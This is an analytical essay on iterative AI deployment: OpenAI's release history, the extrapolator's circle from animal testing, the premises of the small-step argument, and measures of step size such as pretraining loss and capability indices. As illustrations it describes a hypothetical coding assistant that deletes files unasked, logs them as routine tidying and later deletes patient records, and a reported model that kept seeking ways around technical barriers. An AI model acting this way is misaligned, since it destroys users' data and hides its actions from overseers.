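# Releasing AI in small steps as a way of learning: iterative deployment, its argument and its critics

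## What iterative deployment is and the inference it depends on

Iterative deployment means putting each AI model into real use, learning from that use, and applying the lessons to the next model. Its supporters think advanced AI is safer when capability grows in modest steps, because each new system then stays close enough to the last for people to study and correct it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has committed to the idea most explicitly. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes learning from the current system as the way to make the next one safe. Whether that works depends on how much people can learn about a model that hasn't been built yet by studying an existing one.

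### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. The leading ones are large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with an enormous number of adjustable values called parameters or weights. Developers usually start building one with pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a vast body of text, often mixed with images and computer code. A training program adjusts the parameters slightly each time so that the predictions improve. Developers track progress with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text kept out of training. The pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any passage but does not reliably do what a user asks.

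The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, answering a medical question or operating a web browser. An automatic check, a human rater or a second model scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. Much of a current model's skill at long tasks and much of how it responds to users come from this stage. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand, so the developer has to find out by experiment what the model does.

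Before release, staff and outside specialists run the model through batteries of problems, try to provoke harmful behaviour, and add safeguards such as filters on what users may ask. Tests also run during training. Employees often use the model inside the company, for instance to write code, and this can begin well before testing finishes. The developer then releases the model through an app, through a paid connection for other companies' software, or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download, which it cannot undo.

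"Capability" means what a model can do, on one kind of task or across many. "Scaling" means increasing the computing power, data and number of parameters used in training. Scaling has tended to raise capability, but better training methods can also raise it without extra computing power. A developer cannot predict which particular skills a model will have just from knowing that it is ten times larger.

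### Staged releases, pauses and software updates

Iterative deployment is a policy about a series of models. Each model is a generation, which people compare with the ones before and after it.

In a staged release, by contrast, the developer gradually widens access to a single model, perhaps from staff to trusted users to the public. Either policy can exist without the other. A company could build a model far beyond its previous one and release it in stages, or it could release a slight improvement to everyone at once. Staging limits how many people a fault can reach at first, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the new model and its predecessor.

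A pause halts the training or release of more capable models for some time. Researchers can keep studying existing models, with less hurry, but they have no new model to check their predictions against. Iterative deployment, by contrast, assumes that new models keep coming. A developer might still combine the two by pausing between generations to lengthen the observation period, which is the time people have to use and study one model before its successor goes into training, use or release.

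Iterative deployment resembles the older practice of frequent software updates, but differs in how changes are made and why. An engineer who updates an ordinary program changes lines of code that a colleague can read, and if something breaks, the team can usually trace the fault to those lines and undo the change. A new model generation comes out of a training run that alters billions of values together, and nobody can tell from those values how the model's behaviour has changed. A software update is meant to improve the product, whereas learning about the technology is a stated reason for releasing a model under iterative deployment, alongside the ordinary commercial reasons.

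### Judging a model that does not exist yet

Before its next model exists, a developer has to decide whether to train it, which dangers to write tests for, and how tightly to guard the computers that will hold it. The evidence for these decisions comes from existing models. If a filter stops today's model from helping with a cyberattack, and the developer plans to use the same filter on the next model, the plan relies on an inference from a model people have studied to one they have not.

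Biomedical researchers make an inference of the same form whenever they test a substance on animals to learn about people. The philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks took it apart in *Brute Science*, a book on animal experimentation. LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Causal Disanalogy I*, write the basic argument as a schema. The test animal resembles the human in properties *a* to *e*. The animal also has property *f*. So the human probably has *f* too. They then add what the argument needs in order to be any good:

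- the shared properties must be causal ones;
- those properties must be causally connected with *f*;
- there must be no causally relevant differences between the animal and the human.

The requirement that there be no relevant differences is the hard one to meet. Two species can behave alike while working differently inside, because evolution often produces the same function through different mechanisms. Researchers generally do not know before human tests whether such a difference is present.

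Researchers could try to find out whether an animal is a trustworthy stand-in for humans, but LaFollette and Shanks describe a difficulty with this in another chapter, *Evading Causal Disanalogy*. The researchers would need to know a great deal about the human mechanism, which is what they were using the animal to learn about, so the better they could justify using the animal, the less they would need it.

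Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book written with research on language models in mind, Trott asks what justifies the extrapolation if nobody has confirmed the result in the target, and what use the stand-in was if somebody has.

One reply is to assume that results carry over unless there is a known reason to think otherwise, a rule Steel calls simple induction. The objection, as Trott explains, is that this rule makes extrapolation easiest where people know least, because someone who knows nothing about either case will not know of any differences between them. A developer who expects the next model to behave like the current one because nothing suggests otherwise is using this rule, so the same objection applies.

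### Steel's answer, and a mould toxin

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that moulds produce on groundnuts and other crops. Researchers established in the 1960s that it causes liver cancer in rats. But *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* (Eaton, Williams and Coulombe, 2025) reports that a standard laboratory strain of mouse developed no tumours even at 150,000 parts per billion in the diet. Population studies linked the toxin to liver cancer in people, but a correlation can have other causes, and nobody could ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers. This left open whether people respond to the toxin more like rats or more like mice.

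Steel's method, comparative process tracing, begins with the chain of events from cause to effect in the animal. Researchers then compare the two species only at the stages where they are likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome. If any difference early in the chain has to show up at some later stage, researchers need to compare only the later stage.

In rough outline, the chain for aflatoxin begins when liver enzymes convert the toxin into a reactive compound, an epoxide. Other enzymes neutralise some of the epoxide. The rest binds to DNA, the damaged DNA mutates, and a tumour may grow. At the conversion stage, mice seem most at risk. Eaton and colleagues report that mouse liver preparations made the epoxide nearly twice as fast as those from rats and about five times as fast as those from humans. But mice are also better at neutralising it. Their livers hold high levels of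 an enzyme that does this, and mice that lack the gene for it become sensitive to the toxin's liver damage, as a 2020 review, *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation*, recounts. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans. Researchers could reach that conclusion from human cells in dishes and a few partial comparisons, which avoided the circle of having to know the whole human process first.

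Later work complicates the example a little. *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes* (Gerdemann and colleagues, 2023) compared liver cells from all three species. Rat cells seemed to neutralise the epoxide about as well as mouse cells did, but still ended up with far more of the toxin bound to their DNA. Human cells neutralised it poorly. The paper describes the overall patterns as "hardly comparable". The neutralising enzyme therefore distinguishes mice from humans much better than it distinguishes mice from rats, while rats and humans resemble each other further down the chain, where the toxin binds to DNA. This supports Steel's advice to look downstream, but it also suggests that picking the decisive stage in advance is harder than the textbook version implies.

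A wrong choice can be disastrous. Before the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to regulate the immune system, its developers tested it on monkeys whose receptor for the drug was identical to the human one in the part outside the cell. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had caused no harm in the monkeys, and all six had a violent immune reaction. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* explains that this probably happened because the human cells that drove the reaction carry the receptor, while the equivalent monkey cells do not.

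Philosophers have also raised mild doubts about the method. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, pointed out that several different mechanisms can produce the same observed pattern, so successfully extrapolating an effect doesn't show which mechanism produces it in the target. Francesco Guala, in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, thought Steel's analysis was the best so far but suspected that some extrapolations work without tracing any process.

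AI developers can use part of this approach. They know what they changed between one generation and the next, such as adding a new set of reinforcement learning tasks, and they can test the behaviour those changes would plausibly affect. But nobody can yet trace how a training run produces a model's behaviour as completely as toxicologists can trace how a mouldy groundnut leads to a tumour, down to the enzymes involved.

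### How a series of close generations helps

The toxicologist is in a worse position than the developer, partly because the decisive experiment on people is not allowed, while a developer who predicts how the next model will behave can build it and check. The developer also has some choice about how much each model differs from the last, whereas no one can breed a series of species between rat and human.

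In iterative deployment, researchers study one model, predict how its successor will behave, build a successor that differs only slightly, and compare its behavior with the prediction. Where the prediction failed, they correct both the safeguards and their method of prediction, then repeat the process with the new model. Each round needs only the small-step assumption, that the new model resembles the last one closely enough for lessons about the last to hold for it. Within months, researchers have studied the new model as well.

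As a rough illustration, suppose a lesson such as "this filter works" has a 95% chance of still holding after each new generation, independently of the others. Someone who learns it once and relies on it ten generations later is trusting a claim that has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still being true. Someone who rechecks it at every generation relies on only one 95% inference at a time. The lesson still has about a 40% chance of failing somewhere along the way, but rechecking can reveal the failure early, which is valuable if the failure is visible and people can repair the harm done in the meantime.

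The idea has older forms in political thought. Karl Popper argued in the 1940s that nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, and therefore nobody can predict the course of a society that knowledge shapes (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). He recommended piecemeal social engineering over grand redesigns. His piecemeal engineer makes small adjustments, compares expected results with actual ones, and avoids reforms too complex for anyone to tell what caused what (quoted in Econlib, *fine tuning policy*). In "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot survey every aim and option, so they compare policies that differ only slightly from existing ones. He considered this sensible because officials can learn from past steps what similar ones are likely to do, and can remedy a mistake fairly quickly.

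A series of small steps reduces the problem of the extrapolator's circle but does not fully remove it, because the developer has to decide to train the next model before anyone can observe it. A good record of past predictions helps, but relying on that record is itself an extrapolation. LaFollette and Shanks imagine that rats and humans had responded alike to 80% of the chemicals tested so far. The figure would apply to a new chemical only if the earlier ones were representative of it. Similarly, ten generations of models without an unpleasant surprise justify confidence about the eleventh only if the eleventh step is like the other ten. Acting on a lesson from one model can also make the lesson less applicable to the next. Steel calls interventions "structure-altering" when they change the causal system they were meant to steer. Retraining a model to remove a fault may well be such an intervention,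 since the repair adds another difference between the old model and the new.

The inference also depends on what "close" means. LaFollette and Shanks mention two forms of benzopyrene that differ only in how their rings of carbon atoms are arranged. One causes cancer in several species, and the other does not cause it at all. A chemist comparing only their formulas would have found no difference between them. Two models can likewise be close in computing power or test scores, but that leaves open whether they are close in whatever produces their behaviour.

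## The argument for small steps, premise by premise

### From GPT-2 to the "continuous world"

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. That model, GPT-2, could continue an opening passage with a page or so of fairly coherent text, which was new at the time. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, abuse and spam. It instead published a version about 8% of the size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

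In May OpenAI released a larger version, shared the two largest with outside partners, and began calling the process a staged release. A third version followed in August and the full model in November. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers. It describes the process as a feedback loop in which OpenAI watched what people did with a smaller version and used what it learned to decide about the next larger one.

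When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model's parameters private and let customers use the model through a paid API. Part of its reasoning, which it quoted in a later submission to the US government (OpenAI, 2024), was that the API would bring in money. The company also said that it was hard to predict how people would use the model, and that it could tighten access to an API if harmful uses appeared.

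OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the general argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (February 2023), which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one, because people can work out what they want, and write rules, while the stakes are still fairly low. Releasing weaker systems first should also leave fewer situations in which the world has only one chance to get things right. A footnote favoured starting early, partly because less unused computing power would then be available for a sudden jump. In April 2023, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* added that testing alone is not enough, because a laboratory cannot anticipate all the ways people will use or abuse a model, however thorough its tests.

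Critics sometimes forget how much Altman hedged his argument. He said that if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, OpenAI would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". He also expected the last part of the transition to go quickly even if the first part was slow, which is awkward for a strategy that depends on having time to learn.

In March 2025 OpenAI restated the argument as a contrast between two worlds. In a "discontinuous" world, AI systems solve toy problems until one system suddenly transforms everything. Developers learn little from earlier systems about the one that matters, so the best they can do is practice by handling weak models with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 this way. It now believes in a "continuous" world, where the first AGI is one point along a series of increasingly useful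 systems, and gives this as its reason for iterative deployment.

OpenAI qualified this statement too, calling lessons from earlier models, or from models trained by different methods, "useful but not definitive" for future ones. It also said that a future model's risks might be unacceptable even given its benefits, in which case it might confine the model to secure settings or trusted users, or release only things the model had produced. Neither post specifies what evidence would trigger this change. OpenAI's separate policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, was more definite. As the company described it in 2024, it would not release a model it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium".

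### Brundage's objection

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and helped decide how to release GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting that history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said the GPT-2 release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He added that none of the caution was based on thinking AGI would arrive suddenly. He also worried that the new account set up a burden of proof in which people who urge caution look alarmist unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

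The texts mostly support Brundage on the motive for the caution. The 2019 announcement lists kinds of misuse and doesn't mention a sudden arrival of AGI. In an interview recorded on the day of the release, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he called it antiquated to think that AI would be no big deal until it was suddenly a huge one. He thought the evidence increasingly pointed to a more gradual world. A year before the disputed post, OpenAI began its own account of how it releases models with GPT-2's staged release, and said that releases of both products and parameters had shown the benefits of iterative deployment. That account is hard to reconcile with the 2025 post.

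Shevlane's interviews give some support to OpenAI's current description of GPT-2 as a rehearsal. A senior member of the company told him that holding the model back was partly symbolic, and that if researchers did not start changing their publishing habits while it still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important. But someone who expects models to improve steadily for five years has just as much reason to rehearse as someone who expects a sudden leap.

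Brundage's version is also slightly oversimplified. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first announced it was withholding the model, and adopted the term "staged release" only in May. The stages were four sizes of one system, and OpenAI had trained them all before the first release. *Staged release*, an online post about the term, notes that in the GPT-2 era it meant releasing a weaker version before the full one and using the interval to notice problems. OpenAI could use what it learned to decide when to release a larger version, but not to change how it had made that version. Brundage also wrote that the release "foreshadowed" iterative deployment, which seems more accurate.

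Whether the caution was warranted is a separate question, and OpenAI seems to have reconsidered its answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a version of the 2025 post in which OpenAI said it had treated models with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". The current version uses "outsized" instead. Brundage challenged the stronger word, "disproportionate". According to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, he conceded that an immediate full release would probably have been fine, but denied that this made it responsible given what anyone knew at the time.

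That seems right. Nobody knew in February 2019 how much misuse to expect, and the nine-month delay mainly held back researchers who wanted to study the full model. But in a 2024 retrospective quoted by Simon Willison, Jack Clark, another of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, wrote about how hard it is to predict when risks will arrive, how large they will be and how severe their effects will be. He thought this was a big problem for anyone using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

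The charge about the burden of proof is harder to settle. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, so the document as a whole doesn't demand overwhelming evidence. But the passage on GPT-2 comes closer to what Brundage feared, because it attributes the caution to a mistaken view of AI progress. By the logic of iterative deployment, releasing a small version and finding little misuse is a successful experiment, because it gives people a reason to release the next one.

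### Three aims that can come apart

OpenAI presents iterative deployment as a way to learn how a model behaves and how people misuse it, and to give society time to adapt. It also wants people to benefit from its models, but that is a reason to release them at all, not a reason to think small steps are safe. The first three aims go back to GPT-2. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped its reduced release of that model would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adjust to large language models.

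A single release can serve one of these aims and do little for the others. GPT-3 began as a private trial with a small group of users. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of attempts at misuse, many unlike the political disinformation it had prepared for. Some people were promoting dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies. This taught OpenAI a good deal about misuse, but a private trial gives most of society no experience of the technology.

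When a developer publishes a model's parameters, outside researchers can examine the model's internals and anyone with suitable hardware can run it, but the developer can no longer see what people do with it. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It told the US government that it could not have done this if the parameters had been public, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI found new failures in a long-running model by using it internally. Internal use gives the public no time to adapt, however, because people outside the company have not used the model.

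The aims can also conflict. A company that opens a model to everyone on the first day will probably learn about misuse fastest, but everyone else will have the least time to prepare. So when a company reports that iterative deployment worked, it matters which aim it means.

### The five premises

OpenAI has not set out its argument as a list of premises, but the posts seem to rely on something like this:

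1. Successive models are similar in the respects that matter.
2. Failures appear first in forms mild enough to survive.
3. People notice and understand the failures before the next step.
4. The corrections carry over to the next model.
5. Someone controls the size and timing of the steps.

The conclusion is that people can keep each new model acceptably safe by learning from the one before, all the way up to very capable systems.

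Premise 1 is the small-step assumption, and it is false if a new model differs from the last in a way that produces dangerous behaviour. OpenAI relied on a version of this assumption when it released the full GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to go ahead. That was sensible for the risk of convincing fake articles, but the scores were no evidence about dangers the survey did not measure.

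Premise 1 also doesn't follow from the claim that the world is continuous. The premise concerns how much changes between the points at which people stop and look, and progress could be smooth but so fast that two models released six months apart have little in common. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would always differ so little. Mowshowitz goes further and names five OpenAI releases up to early 2025, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, that felt to him like plausible jumps.

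OpenAI's caveat about "different training methods" applies here. When it published the 2025 post, it was moving to models that reason at length in writing before they answer, which it called a new paradigm. In the 2026 trial, OpenAI found that the new model often kept looking for a way around technical barriers that had stopped earlier models.

Premise 2 requires small failures to come before large ones. It would be false if models went straight from being unable to cause some kind of harm to being able to cause a great deal of it, or if they behaved well while weak and badly once strong. Altman's remark about learning while the stakes are low assumes that early and later failures will be of the same kinds.

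Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks to humanity, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully dealt with them. He called this "reckless experimenting on the public". His objection doesn't strictly refute premise 2, because the argument accepts mild harms for the sake of learning. But it raises a question of fairness that the argument leaves out, since the people harmed may not have agreed to take part.

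Premise 3 requires people both to notice a failure and to understand it. They may miss it because they are watching for something else, because it leaves no trace, or because the next version arrives first. At the end of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Anyone could run the published versions privately, so the lack of evidence was only mildly reassuring. It also matters who examines the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral board choose who receives early access, partly because auditors who depend on the developer might fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

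OpenAI misunderstood how propagandists might use GPT-3. It expected them to want long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the model's output. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts amplifying misleading content were the greater risk. It learned this because it had time to run the study. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. If Altman was right that the final stages will go quickly, premise 3 will be hardest to satisfy when mistakes do the most harm.

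Premise 4 holds only if a correction does not depend on some peculiarity of the old model. OpenAI's attempt to detect machine-written text shows how a correction can become less effective as models improve. The company trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full GPT-2's output, but it found that larger models' text was harder to recognise and expected the problem to grow. Training the detector on text from a larger model made it more accurate, so in this case the method of building detectors carried over to newer models better than any particular detector did. Even then, the accuracy fell short of the 99.9% or more that OpenAI had estimated a detector in real use would probably need.

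OpenAI's broader answer is to look for safety methods that get stronger as models become more capable, such as having models criticise each other's work. Such methods would make premise 4 much easier to defend. The company believes these methods can extend to systems far beyond human ability, but writes that nobody has proved it yet.

OpenAI argues least for premise 5 in its posts. In 2025 the company called it "an advantage for safety" that models had been growing steadily more useful, which treats the steady pace as good fortune rather than something anyone arranged. Altman had been more open about the problem two years earlier, when he thought that leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth in computing power used for new models, and that coordinating to slow down at critical moments would probably be important. The premise is false if a competitor, a thief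 or a technical surprise sets the pace, or if a developer could slow down but won't.

Even the GPT-2 release was only partly under OpenAI's control. By August 2019 the company had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and others released larger language models before the final stage. Shevlane estimates that the computing needed to reproduce GPT-2 cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000. Several groups held back their own large versions until OpenAI had released its own, but some researchers knowingly did not wait. Shevlane calls the result a partial success because it took about four to seven months before a malicious actor could have downloaded something similar. Stability AI was less successful in 2022. It offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the parameters, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient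 of Generative AI Release*.

Control over the pace (premise 5) matters partly because it can help make the other premises true. A developer who finds that the next model is too different can build a smaller step, and one who does not yet understand a failure can wait. Mowshowitz, who currently supports gradual release, writes that iterative deployment can be great only if people use it in part to work out when to stop. Without control over the pace, they might work that out correctly and still be unable to stop.

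### When one premise fails

Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that occasionally deletes files nobody asked it to touch. Customers lose an afternoon's work and complain, and the company trains the assistant to ask before deleting anything. The next model is slightly better at coding and still asks before it deletes. In this example all five premises hold, and iterative deployment works.

Suppose instead that the assistant logs each deletion as routine tidying. Customers blame their colleagues, and nobody traces the losses to the assistant for a year. After four months the company releases a successor that is only slightly more capable. A hospital connects the new model to its live database, and the model deletes patient records. Premise 3 failed because nobody had traced the first losses by the time the successor was released. The other premises held, since the two models were alike,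 the first losses were mild, the correction would have worked on both models, and the company set its own schedule.

A false premise does not guarantee a disaster, because the hospital might still have a backup. OpenAI says it layers its safeguards so that one failure does not lead straight to harm. But if the records survive, it will be because of the backup rather than the small difference between the two models.

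## How the size of a step can be measured

The hospital example assumed that the second coding assistant was "only slightly more capable" than the first. A developer who wants to keep steps small has to put a number on "slightly", ideally before training the new model. The usual measures are training compute, pretraining loss, a capability index, time horizon and calendar time. The size of the step between two models often depends on which measure is used.

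### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. If a model uses every parameter in every prediction, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers can estimate this number before the run starts, which is the main advantage of compute as a measure.

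OpenAI uses the numbers in its model names to show the size of a step. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on OpenAI staff discussing that model, quotes one of them describing each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increment.

Measuring a step by compute leaves out improvements in how well a developer uses that compute. Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public text collections and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on fairly easy benchmarks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they report that better data made training about 12 times as efficient over the period, while better designs made it about 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of a frontier run, so the exact figures may not hold at larger scales.

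A developer could hold compute constant from one generation to the next and still take large steps. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report by 机器之心, adds that outsiders had often guessed too high.

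### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures what the computing power achieved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Researchers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do this for every token in a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities of the N tokens that actually came next, then:

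cross-entropy loss L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^L

For a text of two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2:

L = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.2) / 2 = (0.693 + 1.609) / 2 ≈ 1.151

perplexity = e^1.151 ≈ 3.16

On average, this model's uncertainty was about equal to that of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The loss L is the logarithm of the perplexity, so researchers also call L the log-perplexity.

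OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most AI techniques merely harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a system to predict or compress an enormous amount of data. On this view, tracking how well a model predicts means tracking the source of its other abilities. He wants developers to compare models by their loss, a measure of prediction error, and perhaps to agree on common limits based partly on it.

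OpenAI's post puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These differences in loss look small. Converting each loss L into the typical probability that a model gives the correct next token (e^−L, a geometric mean) yields 37% for GPT-3.5, 40% for GPT-4, 47% for the mathematician, and about 50% for the window Pachocki is watching. Nobody could have guessed from the numbers alone how large a difference in capability ten percentage points would make. Pachocki concedes that he does not know what the next capabilities will be, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

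Loss is useful as a scale because developers can forecast it before a training run, and because it doesn't have the ceiling that made many benchmarks useless once models got every question right. It probably has a floor, since some of what people write is unpredictable, but nobody knows where that floor is.

### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old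 rate and less than five months at the new one.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR later widened its estimate to between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but possible. He adds that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

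The tokenizer matters because loss is an average per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. A model whose tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while one whose tokenizer cuts it into 125 has a loss of 0.8. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, David Manheim (2026) pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to any fixed limit than they are. OpenAI employees replied that it is easy to adjust for this. Dividing the total loss by characters instead of tokens would make most of the correction.

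The change of tokenizer probably doesn't explain the bend in OpenAI's own series, because it came in 2024, two years too early. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, and if it cuts code into fewer pieces, the uncorrected figures would make GPT-4o and its successors look slightly worse than they should compared with GPT-4. That would hide some progress before 2026 and exaggerate the contrast with what followed, but it would not create a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

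The bend may also have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of accumulated research then arrived at once. This fits Mowshowitz's observation that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. This explanation would make the fall less alarming as a forecast, because a backlog can clear only once. It makes little difference to the size of the step, though, since people who have to study a new model face the same gap whether its causes built up over two months or two years.

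Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index bends at the same point, which is harder to explain. Techkoll describes a hypothesis that three METR researchers offered in a note of 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by working through a problem at length before answering. Progress at this can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly moves, and OpenAI's models may have relied on it and on lower loss in different proportions over time. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, perhaps because its loss had never flattened as OpenAI's did.

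### A capability index

A capability index starts from what finished models can do. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the tests together. For model m and benchmark b:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When α = 1, a model scores 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% if its capability is one unit higher, and 88% if it is two units higher. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*,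 not every model has to be tested on every benchmark.

The units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Anthropic introduced its own version when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview, whose score appeared to jump ahead of its predecessors. That version covers about 300 models and uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, so the companion page *Epoch AI* warns against comparing these scores directly with the public ones.

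In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and comparing losses with index scores to show how much loss leaves out. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The table combines his figures for four OpenAI models, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with release dates from Epoch AI.

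| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index | Months after GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 0 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 9.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 11 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in pretraining loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 differs from GPT-4o by 14 times as much as o3 does in loss, but by less than half as much on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and so does not affect pretraining loss.

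Measurement error cannot explain the reversal between GPT-4.5 and o3, because their plausible ranges on Epoch's public index don't overlap. GPT-4.5's is 131 to 139 and o3's is 144 to 149. The smallest Sonnet step is less certain. The October 2024 model that people call Claude 3.6 Sonnet has a range of 129 to 139, which includes its predecessor's score of 130, so the step could have been close to zero.

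Loss and index score can also agree. Anthropic's unreleased internal model of November 2026 had a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher index score than the company's best public model.

Kaplan sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss ignores reinforcement learning. The second is that developers can shift the number by changing how they arrange the training or format the test. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick, but a subtler version might be hard to tell from an honest change in training method. The third drawback is that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning,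 which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

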